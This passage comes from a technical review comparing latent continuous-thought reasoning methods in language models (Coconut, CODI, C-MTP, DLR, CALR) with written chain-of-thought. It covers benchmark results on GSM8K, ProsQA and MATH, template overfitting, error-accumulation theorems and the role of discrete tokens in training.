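| Written reasoning, steps | 25.0 | 92.5 | 49.4 |
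| Coconut, steps | 8.2 | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| Written reasoning, time | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Coconut, time | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored 19.5 points higher than written reasoning, but written reasoning is a weak baseline there, scoring only 0.8 points higher than a model that answered immediately. The puzzle about Tom shows why writing out the reasoning is difficult. After "Tom is a terpus", the model has to choose among four statements about terpuses. If it writes that every terpus is a fompus, it can only continue to yerpus, where the chain ends. Hao and colleagues found that the written reasoner often invented a link that wasn't in the puzzle or followed a valid path to the wrong category.

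They argue that Coconut avoids this by searching several paths at once. To see which paths it was considering, they made the model switch to writing after one or two thoughts and measured the probability of each category it might write first. In a puzzle about Alex, the most likely category after one thought was lempus, at 0.33. After two thoughts, it was rorpus, at 0.87. Rorpus is reached through grimpus, not lempus, so the model hadn't committed to lempus after the first thought. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first thought than after the second. The probabilities were also more accurate for categories close to the end of a path, which supports the idea that it helps to delay a decision until the options are easier to judge.

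But a spread of probabilities isn't by itself evidence of a search, because any language model that is unsure of its next word produces one, including a model that reasons in writing. The pause-token control is stronger evidence against the search explanation, since it did about as well as Coconut without feeding any hidden states back. Stepwise internalization also did about as well, with no thoughts at all. These models learned from written steps and then beat a model that writes them, so learning from text doesn't limit a model to the accuracy of written reasoning. But the continuous thoughts can't explain the gain. The final phase of training may explain more of it, because it optimises the answer directly and the model has no written steps to get wrong.

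On ProntoQA, the size of the latent model's lead depends on who trained the written-reasoning baseline. Chen and colleagues' latent model beat their written reasoner by almost 17 points. Hao and colleagues trained a much stronger written reasoner, and their latent model, Coconut, beat it by one point.

On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, however, Coconut scores 8.8 points lower than written reasoning, although it takes about a third of the time. Hao and colleagues also trained models to skip the first few written steps and write only the rest. These models lost accuracy quickly as their solutions got shorter, and Coconut was more accurate at a similar length. Coconut therefore beats written reasoning when both have to be brief, but not when the written solution can run to its full 25 tokens.

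### Three ways to write the same solution

Most of the solutions people want from a reasoning model are much longer than that. Yerram and colleagues tested how latent methods cope with three kinds of text, which average about 25, 62 and 350 tokens. In one problem, Bella buys 18 packs of 12 chocolates and gives away six packs. How many dozens does she have left? The equation-only solution is

18\*12=216, 216−6\*12=144, 144/12=12

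The second kind puts each equation in a sentence. The third is a solution written by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in its own style. Its solution to the problem included a plan and numbered steps, with the known facts listed under each step and a separate step for the 72 chocolates in the six packs.

Yerram and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the first two kinds and tested it on GSM8K and three other sets of word problems. GSM-Hard puts much larger numbers into GSM8K's problems, while SVAMP and MultiArith are easier. C-MTP and CoLaR, the two methods that average or sum token embeddings, used two tokens per thought here:

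| Training text and test | Written | CODI | SIM-CoT | C-MTP | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, GSM8K | 61.9% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 53.3% | 41.2% |
| Equations, GSM-Hard | 14.2% | 12.4% | 12.5% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Equations, SVAMP | 65.0% | 60.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 52.5% |
| Equations, MultiArith | 98.9% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Sentences, GSM8K | 53.7% | 47.8% | 44.4% | 43.5% | 23.5% |
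| Sentences, GSM-Hard | 13.0% | 11.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Sentences, SVAMP | 60.9% | 56.8% | 55.2% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Sentences, MultiArith | 96.3% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 72.2% |

The latent methods beat the written model only on MultiArith, where nearly every model solves nearly every problem. Comparing equation solutions with sentence solutions is the best available test of text length alone, because the problems are the same but the sentence solutions are about two and a half times as long. CODI kept 86% of the written model's GSM8K accuracy with equations and 89% with sentences, so the longer text did not hurt it relative to the written model. C-MTP fell from 86% to 81% and CoLaR from 67% to 44%. Yerram and colleagues attribute the difference to filler words, which CODI has to drop to fit its reasoning into six thoughts, while the other two methods have to predict all of them.

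The same reasoning may explain CODI's one clear win. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, CODI beat written reasoning on CommonsenseQA, where the solutions are ordinary sentences with little calculation. But this win doesn't establish that the model reasoned through its latent thoughts. Li and colleagues found that deleting single thoughts on this benchmark changed few answers.

The equation task is harder for latent methods than the Llama results suggest. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Yerram and colleagues got 68.2% on GSM8K with written equations, 50.6% with C-MTP and 44.5% with CODI. They left out SIM-CoT because its training was too unstable on this model. On GSM-Hard, written reasoning scored 26.2%, C-MTP 11.8% and CODI 10.5%. The latent methods lost more than half of the accuracy there even though the written solutions averaged only 57 tokens, so large numbers can apparently hurt latent reasoning as much as long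 text does.

### The collapse on MATH

For the third kind of text, Yerram and colleagues turned to MATH, where each model learned from its own correct solutions:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy | Steps | Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, written | 24.0% | 827 | 53.5% | 645 |
| Fine-tuned, written | 23.8% | 350 | 52.8% | 547 |
| C-MTP, two tokens per thought | 7.4% | 164 | 14.2% | 272 |
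| CODI, 6 thoughts | 8.5% | 6 | 12.4% | 6 |
| CODI, 10 thoughts | 9.9% | 10 | 14.5% | 10 |
| CODI, 20 thoughts | 7.9% | 20 | 13.0% | 20 |

Yerram and colleagues summarise this as a fall to about 35% of the written model's accuracy. That figure fits Llama, where the latent methods kept 31% to 42%, but on Qwen they kept only 24% to 28%.

C-MTP's results are consistent with errors accumulating along the chain. It always packs two tokens into a thought, so longer text means more thoughts. If each thought carries the same small risk of ruining a solution that the written model would have got right, a risk of 0.62% reproduces the 81% of the written model's accuracy that C-MTP kept over 34 thoughts on sentences. The same risk predicts 36% over the 164 thoughts it used on MATH with Llama, where it actually kept 31%. This crude estimate suggests that length could explain most of the fall. Yerram and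 colleagues also found that the model usually got the words right but then dropped a sign, lost a digit or miscalculated, and couldn't recover.

CODI needs a different explanation, since its number of thoughts is fixed. Too much compression is the obvious candidate, but reducing it didn't help. With 10 thoughts, each replaces about 35 of Llama's tokens, compared with about 10 on the sentence version of GSM8K. Doubling the thoughts to 20 halves the number of tokens each one replaces, yet accuracy fell on both models. As in the earlier experiments with extra latents, CODI couldn't make good use of the additional thoughts.

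The comparison also puts the latent methods at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning barely changed the models that reason in writing, because they were trained on text they could already produce. The latent models had to learn a new way of reasoning from the same small amount of data. MATH has 7,500 training problems, and each model could use only those it had solved, while GSM8k-Aug has 385,000. Text length, difficulty and the amount of data all differ between the two datasets. Training on long solutions to GSM8K problems, like Qwen's answer about Bella, would help to separate their effects. The results also don't include a model that answers immediately, so we can't tell whether the latent thoughts contributed anything on MATH.

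### A dataset built from a hundred templates

GSM8k-Aug makes latent methods look good not only because its equations are short but also because its solutions are repetitive. Yerram and colleagues found that many of them follow the same few templates. The 10 most common templates cover 28.3% of the problems, the top 100 cover 53.3% and the top 500 cover 66.5%. About 3,000 templates, fewer than 1% of the number of problems, cover 80%.

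The two most common templates are a single division, with 24,353 problems, and a single multiplication, with 22,451. Together they make up 12% of the dataset, and neither has an intermediate result that a latent thought could store. A model could also learn to recognise a common template from the question and apply it as a unit, which would help on GSM8K but not on problems with a new structure.

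In their test on held-out templates, Yerram and colleagues split the templates for each solution length into two halves, trained on one half and tested on new problems from both. Averaged over the two directions, the accuracies were:

| Steps | C-MTP, familiar templates | C-MTP, new templates | CODI, familiar templates | CODI, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 57.0% | 75.8% | 57.7% |
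| 3 | 55.9% | 44.5% | 41.1% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

Both methods lose accuracy on new templates, so part of what they learn depends on familiar structures. But the results don't fully support Yerram and colleagues' claim that C-MTP generalises better in every setting, or their explanation that CODI overfits. On two-step problems, CODI did better than C-MTP in one of the two directions, 63.8% to 60.4%. On three- and four-step problems, C-MTP was already about 15 points ahead on familiar templates. Moving from familiar to new templates lowered CODI's accuracy by 14.4 points with three steps and only 2.7 with four, while C-MTP's fell by 11.4 and 8.6. CODI's main trouble with longer problems seems to be that it doesn't learn them well even on familiar templates.

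The experiment didn't include written reasoning either. A model that writes its steps might lose just as much on new templates, in which case the repetition would inflate the scores of both kinds of model. The test does show that a latent reasoner's GSM8K score after training on GSM8k-Aug overstates how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

### A thought for every token

If compression causes the shortfall, more thoughts should remove it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a reconstruction loss, two thoughts per step did better than one on GPT-2. When they used one thought per written token, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but didn't pass it. They base their claim that imitation has a ceiling on this result.

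It is good evidence that compression accounts for much of the gap. It is weaker evidence on whether a latent reasoner can do better than text, because a decoder has to recover one particular token from each latent thought. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the written solution in another form, using as many steps as writing does. Chen and colleagues accept that going beyond the text would take a further stage of training in which the model stops imitating it.

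### Larger models

Latent methods come closest to written reasoning on GPT-2, the weakest model that researchers commonly use. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the gap between CODI and written reasoning on GSM8K grew from less than one point on GPT-2 to nearly 11 points on the 3B and 8B Llama models, because written reasoning improved more with model size.

Coconut's advantage over answering directly also shrank in larger models. It was 17.6 points on GPT-2, but Hao and colleagues measured only 5.7 on Llama 3.2-3B (26.0% to 31.7%) and 1.4 on Llama 3-8B (42.2% to 43.6%). They suspect that the larger models' heavier pretraining on language is the cause, but those models also got much lighter Coconut training, with one thought per step instead of two and a single epoch for each stage after the first. Kuzina and colleagues got 41.7% from the instruction-tuned 3B model when it answered directly,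 well above the 31.7% that Hao and colleagues' version reached with Coconut. The small gains may therefore be due more to the training than to the models' size.

Not every method shows this growing gap. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* beat written reasoning on all three of its Llama models, with the widest margin on the largest. None of these comparisons used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

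### Wins over written reasoning

Other latent reasoners have beaten their written baselines on arithmetic, usually by a small margin. On GPT-2, Coconut with SIM-CoT's decoder scored about two points higher than the written baseline. On Llama-3.2-1B, KaVa scored 2.5 points higher when both models learned from solutions written in sentences. But when the same Llama model learned to write equations, which are shorter, it scored about six points higher than KaVa.

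*Latent-GRPO* provides the most favourable evidence for latent reasoning on long solutions. On the harder maths problems, its latent model scored about three points below the written one after supervised training, but about four points above it after reinforcement learning, with less than a third as many steps. This fits the ceiling argument, in which imitation leaves the student slightly below the written reasoning it learns from, and rewarding correct answers lets it go further. However, the written baseline may have hit its length limit, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

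The temporal residual has larger gains on even longer solutions, but it writes those solutions out in full. Its results show that a carried state can improve written reasoning, but not that it can replace it.

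## What discrete tokens contribute to training

The temporal residual keeps every written token and has the best results on long solutions. If tokens were only a bottleneck, a model should gain from dropping them. The bandwidth bounds of Chen and colleagues make the bottleneck look severe. At one reliable bit per coordinate, six GPT-2 thoughts could hold 4,608 bits, while 25 written tokens could hold at most about 390. Even at a tenth of a bit per coordinate, the thoughts would hold more than the text. Real text carries well below its maximum, because grammar and meaning rule out most sequences of tokens.

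### Capacity is not learnability

Arithmetic needs very little of this capacity. The results in the egg problem are 24, 15 and 30, and a whole number below 1,000 takes at most 10 bits. All three fit easily into the written solution, so a wider channel would add little.

A channel's capacity is the number of messages it could distinguish. To use that capacity, a model has to learn to encode information in its latent thoughts and decode it later. For example, the layers that produce a thought must represent the numbers 24 and 25 with different vectors, and the layers that read it must respond to the difference. The model can do neither at the start of training. A better way of storing 24 doesn't lower the loss until later layers can read it, and attending to thoughts doesn't help those layers until the thoughts hold information. With written tokens, the model can already do both, because pretraining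 has taught it when to write 24 and how to process it as input.

Many researchers hope that a latent thought will use its spare capacity for superposition, holding several candidate solutions at once. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that it is unclear whether language models do this, despite the theoretical arguments. Aswal and colleagues found search-like patterns in the thoughts of Coconut and CODI, but the same patterns appeared in control models that lacked the recurrence or the curriculum. The patterns also didn't always affect what the model did.

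### Problems that favour each kind of reasoning

On some problems, vectors have a provable advantage over tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a problem as a graph in which each node is one operation. It proves that written reasoning can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes, while latent reasoning can do so in a number proportional to the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest path. This is because a token records the result of one node, while a wide enough vector can hold the results of all the nodes at the same depth, and the network can compute them in parallel.

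The egg problem consists of three operations in a row, so latent reasoning saves nothing. Adding 64 numbers one at a time takes 63 steps, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, needs only six rounds.

Xu and Sato also state the advantage in terms of circuits. The class $\mathsf{TC}^k$ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and depth of order $(\log n)^k$ can solve for inputs of length $n$, using gates that include majority votes. With $(\log n)^k$ iterations and numbers stored to about $\log n$ bits, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$. Written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$. If $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$ is strictly smaller than $\mathsf{TC}^k$, as is usually assumed but not proven, latent reasoning can solve some problems that written reasoning cannot solve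 in the same number of steps.

Their experiments compared looped transformers with models that write out their steps:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements | 0.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
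| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

In the group task, the model has to find the combined effect of 64 operations whose order matters, such as shuffles of a few cards. Six loops were enough for a perfect score, which matches log₂ 64 = 6. However, step counts understate how much computation the looped model uses, because each loop reprocesses every position, whereas a written step processes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step still take comparable time, since generating one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

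These theorems concern what a model could compute with the right weights, and they don't address whether training would find those weights. They also allow a different model for each input length, with more parameters as the graph grows. Xu and Sato's theorems cover both Coconut and looped transformers, but their experiments used only looped transformers, which they found easier to train.

Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where random sampling helps. A program can use random trials to estimate how many variable assignments make a logical formula true, and a model that samples its written tokens can do the same. A latent reasoner, as Xu and Sato define it, computes deterministically until it samples an output token. They prove that written reasoning can approximate some counts that latent reasoning can't, assuming that efficiently approximating some counts requires randomness.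 When they asked models for random valid colourings of a graph, written reasoning spread its answers more evenly than the looped model, which concentrated on a smaller subset. The proof doesn't apply to latent reasoners that add noise to their thoughts, as several do for reinforcement learning.

### Rounding to a token

Writing a token also removes small errors. Suppose the model gives 24 a score of 6 and 25 a score of 4, and a disturbance changes these to 5.6 and 4.3. The model still writes 24, and the next step receives exactly the embedding it would have received anyway. Zou and colleagues call a disturbance $\epsilon_k$ to the scores $l_k^*$ sub-decisional if it leaves the top token unchanged:

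$$\mathrm{argmax}(l_k^* + \epsilon_k) = \mathrm{argmax}(l_k^*)$$

Their Theorem 4.7 states that if every disturbance is sub-decisional, the last written step $\hat s_M$ always matches the step $s_M^*$ from an undisturbed run:

$$\mathbb{P}[\hat s_M \neq s_M^*] = 0$$

This follows almost directly from the assumption, which excludes every disturbance that changes the chosen token. If a disturbance changed one token in a thousand, about 30% of 350-token solutions would contain a changed token. In those solutions, rounding would preserve the mistake exactly instead of removing it.

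A written step can absorb more disturbance when the top token's score is further ahead of the runner-up's. Zou and colleagues show that a token with probability $p$ leads by at least $\log(p/(1-p))$. This minimum lead is 4.6 for $p = 0.99$ but only 0.4 for $p = 0.6$.

A continuous thought goes into the next step without rounding. Theorem 4.8 models this as a chain $h_k = f(h_{k-1})$, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to each of the $d$ coordinates at every step. The Lipschitz constant $L_F$ limits how much $f$ can stretch the distance between two thoughts. After $M$ steps, the theorem puts the expected squared error at

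$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_M\rVert^2 = \frac{1 - L_F^{2M}}{1 - L_F^2}\; d\sigma^2$$

Since $d\sigma^2$ is the error from a single step, the fraction gives the factor by which the error grows:

| Lipschitz constant | 6 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 10.2 | 66,000 |

The formula grows exponentially with the number of thoughts when the constant $L_F$ is above 1, but levels off at $1/(1 - L_F^2)$ when it is below 1. For a constant of 0.9, that limit is 5.3, and a chain of 1,000 thoughts would be barely noisier than a chain of 20, although Zou and colleagues write that error accumulates even for stable functions.

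The proof in the paper's appendix also supports less than the theorem claims. It derives an inequality, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. A constant of 1.1 allows explosive growth but doesn't guarantee it, because $f$ might stretch only a few directions. The chain also leaves out attention. In a real model, each thought can attend to the question and to every earlier thought, which gives the model a chance to recover from a bad state.

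Keeping the constant below 1 shrinks meaningful differences between thoughts as well as errors. If one thought stands for 24 eggs and another for 25, then after 50 steps with a constant of 0.9, at most 0.5% of the distance between them remains, unless attention restores the information. Rounding avoids this trade-off because it removes small deviations around a token while keeping different tokens apart.

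A network could learn to do the same without tokens by pulling its thoughts towards a set of well-separated points. It would shrink distances near each point and stretch them between points, which a single Lipschitz constant can't describe. The thoughts in Gatmiry and colleagues' parity task may work this way, because each only has to represent +1 or −1. Two widely spaced values are much easier to keep apart than all the numbers that might appear in a word problem.

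*Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (Wang, 2026) describes a related problem in text generation. Generating an image from continuous vectors in a few deterministic steps works, but the same approach produces incoherent text. Wang attributes this to geometry, not to a lack of training or scale. A small error in an image vector changes the image only slightly, but a text vector that doesn't yet correspond to a single token can decode to the wrong word.

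### Errors in trained models

Zou and colleagues tested their theory by adding noise to GPT-2. Written reasoning kept its accuracy at low noise levels and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K declined even at the lowest noise levels. Both curves have the predicted shape, but the noise entered the two models at different places. In the written-reasoning model, they added it just before the output matrix, so it could affect later steps only by changing a token. In Coconut, they added it directly to the state that the model fed back.

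Every Coconut run used six thoughts, so the experiment doesn't test whether errors grow with chain length. A trained network's errors also come from imperfect learning, not from random noise added when it runs. Unlike independent noise, they may well point in the same direction at each step.

With noise in its thoughts, Coconut lost less accuracy on ProsQA than on GSM8K. Zou and colleagues suggest that exploratory tasks are less sensitive to imprecise states. But Coconut scores almost the same on ProsQA without any thoughts, which is a simpler explanation for why noise in them does little harm.

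Chen and colleagues looked for errors that arise without added noise. They measured how well their decoder recovered the written steps at each of the six positions, and found that the decoder's loss rose along the chain under every training method. They attribute this information decay to small errors that build up when a model continues from its own states. The decay was worst in models trained without a reconstruction loss, and they argue that the reconstruction loss "resets" the drift by keeping each thought decodable.

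Another possible cause is that later steps are harder to predict from any source. Chen and colleagues use the decoder's loss as a measure of information because the uncertainty of the written steps is constant for a given dataset. That works for comparing two models on the same step, but it may not work for comparing different steps, because the sixth step may be more uncertain than the first. Taking the same measurement on the hidden states of a model that writes its reasoning would help separate the two causes.

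The share of valid equations in C-MTP's output also falls along the chain. Yerram and colleagues plot this share next to that of a model that reasons in writing, but only for problems that that model solved, which makes written reasoning look more reliable than it is. C-MTP samples tokens before averaging them, so it rounds at every step. Its errors therefore can't come from a lack of rounding, and rounding to a wrong digit doesn't stop the error from spreading.

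### Text as a shared training resource

Reasoning that one model writes as text can be used to train another. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in GSM8k-Aug, and researchers have used them to train GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4's hidden states would have been much harder to use, because their coordinates have no fixed meaning in another network. An enormous amount of human-written text also already exists, while there is no comparable supply of continuous thoughts. Ouro was pretrained on 7.7 trillion tokens, whereas the equations in GSM8k-Aug total roughly 10 million. Text also makes teacher forcing possible.

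Tokens keep the model's inputs familiar too, because even a strange sentence consists of embeddings that the first layer has processed many times.

AI safety researchers make similar arguments about neuralese on online forums. Some argue that pretraining needs an exact output to imitate, and that reinforcement learning can't easily make up for the lack of one because it needs a model that already gets some answers right. They also expect a pretrained model to handle neuralese badly because neuralese lies outside its training distribution. One commenter adds that discrete outputs may improve performance by keeping the model within that distribution.

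Huginn and Ouro weaken the first argument, because they were pretrained with recurrence and needed no targets beyond the written tokens. The temporal residual shows that unfamiliar inputs are also less of a barrier than they seem. The argument about reinforcement learning has held up better, since *Latent-GRPO* started from a model that had already learned latent reasoning from written solutions. In all these cases, text provided the training signal that made the continuous states useful.

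### Turning thoughts into new tokens

If text is easy to learn from because it is discrete, a model could reason in a new set of discrete symbols that are more compact than words. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* They argue that continuous thoughts are hard to train because they lack fixed reference points for step-by-step supervision. They say this makes training sequential and slow, chains unstable and the thoughts unreadable.

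DLR first turns each written solution into an image of its text. An encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images, compresses the image into a short series of vectors $h_i$. The program replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned table of $K$ code vectors $c_k$:

$$a_i = \arg\min_k\,\lVert h_i + \epsilon_i - c_k\rVert$$

The random noise $\epsilon_i$ encourages the use of more of the codes in the table during training. A decoder has to recover the original text from the chosen codes, so the codes have to retain information about that text.

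The language model then treats the codes as extra tokens in its vocabulary. Training first aligns the new embeddings with the frozen model, then teaches the model to produce the codes and the answer with the ordinary next-token loss. Because the codes are known in advance, training can process all positions in parallel. The model also samples codes from a probability distribution, so GRPO can be applied without modification.

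DLR gives up much of the bandwidth that made vectors attractive. One code from a table of $K$ entries carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so a code from a table of 65,536 entries would carry at most 16 bits, about the same as a GPT-2 token. Chang and colleagues report that DLR needs up to 20 times fewer steps than written text. That saving comes from a more compact vocabulary, and no hidden state passes from one step to the next.

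They also report higher accuracy than earlier latent methods, but they took their baseline scores from other papers, and some of those scores look too low. They list CODI at 7.3% on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B. The same model scores 27.4% when fine-tuned to answer immediately and 83.1% when fine-tuned on written reasoning.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested whether DLR's answers depend on its codes. They compared DLR after supervised training with Render-of-Thought (RoT), which learns continuous thoughts from the same kind of rendered text. These are the accuracies after they changed the latents but left the question in place:

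| Change to the latents | RoT, continuous | DLR, discrete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% |
| Latents from another problem | 42% | about 53% |
| The same latents for every problem | 43% | about 53% |
| Random latents of the same length | 1% | 52% |
| Latents deleted | 1% | 51% |

DLR works almost as well without its codes. RoT fails without its thoughts, but it still works with thoughts taken from any other problem, and a decoder recovered no reasoning from them. Known targets, parallel training and a discrete vocabulary therefore don't stop a model from bypassing its latents, as models with continuous thoughts do. The bypass occurs because a model can lower the loss by working from the question while it learns to produce the latents as a separate task.

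The test didn't cover DLR's reinforcement learning stage, which adds a reward for good codes. A decoder turns the codes into text, and a second language model reads the question and the text and tries to answer the question. But this second model might answer it correctly without using the text, so a high reward doesn't guarantee that the codes were useful. Even if the text is sound, the reward doesn't require DLR's own answer to depend on it.

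CALR keeps the latents continuous but trains the model not to bypass them. During training, a frozen reader has to produce the answer from the thoughts without seeing the question, and a frozen decoder has to recover the written solution from the same thoughts. With 32 thoughts each on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, CALR scored 63.8% and RoT scored 37.8%. (RoT scored 43% in the earlier test, presumably because the settings were different.) CALR also scored higher than the discrete model, though the two may not have used the same number of latents. The result suggests that a latent reasoner can benefit from written text as a training target without rounding its thoughts to discrete symbols.

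### Tokens with a continuous channel

A model can use both tokens and vectors, as in latent feedback designs such as the temporal residual. The token provides the training target, a familiar input and the probability that reinforcement learning needs, while the hidden state can carry information the token leaves out.

A discrete token corrects errors only in the information it records. If the model writes 24, the next step receives exactly 24, but nothing rounds the rest of the carried state. Small errors still seem to fade, since extra feedback passes barely change the loss under the temporal residual's best training recipe.

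Other designs switch between continuous thoughts and written text, and Yerram and colleagues see their results as evidence that models need this flexibility. The error formula suggests why switching could help. At a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the upper bound on squared error reaches 66,000 times the single-step error after 50 thoughts. If the model wrote down its result after every six thoughts and continued only from the text, the bound would never exceed 10.2 times the single-step error. But the model would lose any information the text left out, and a single GPT-2 token can record at most about 16 bits.

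The same combination appears in diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise from many positions at once. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* that continuous versions usually perform worse than discrete ones, despite theoretical results in favour of latent reasoning. They argue that the continuous space is still worth using, and they combine it with discrete tokens.

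Keeping a token at every step loses most of the length reduction that made latent reasoning attractive, although the temporal residual shortened solutions a little.
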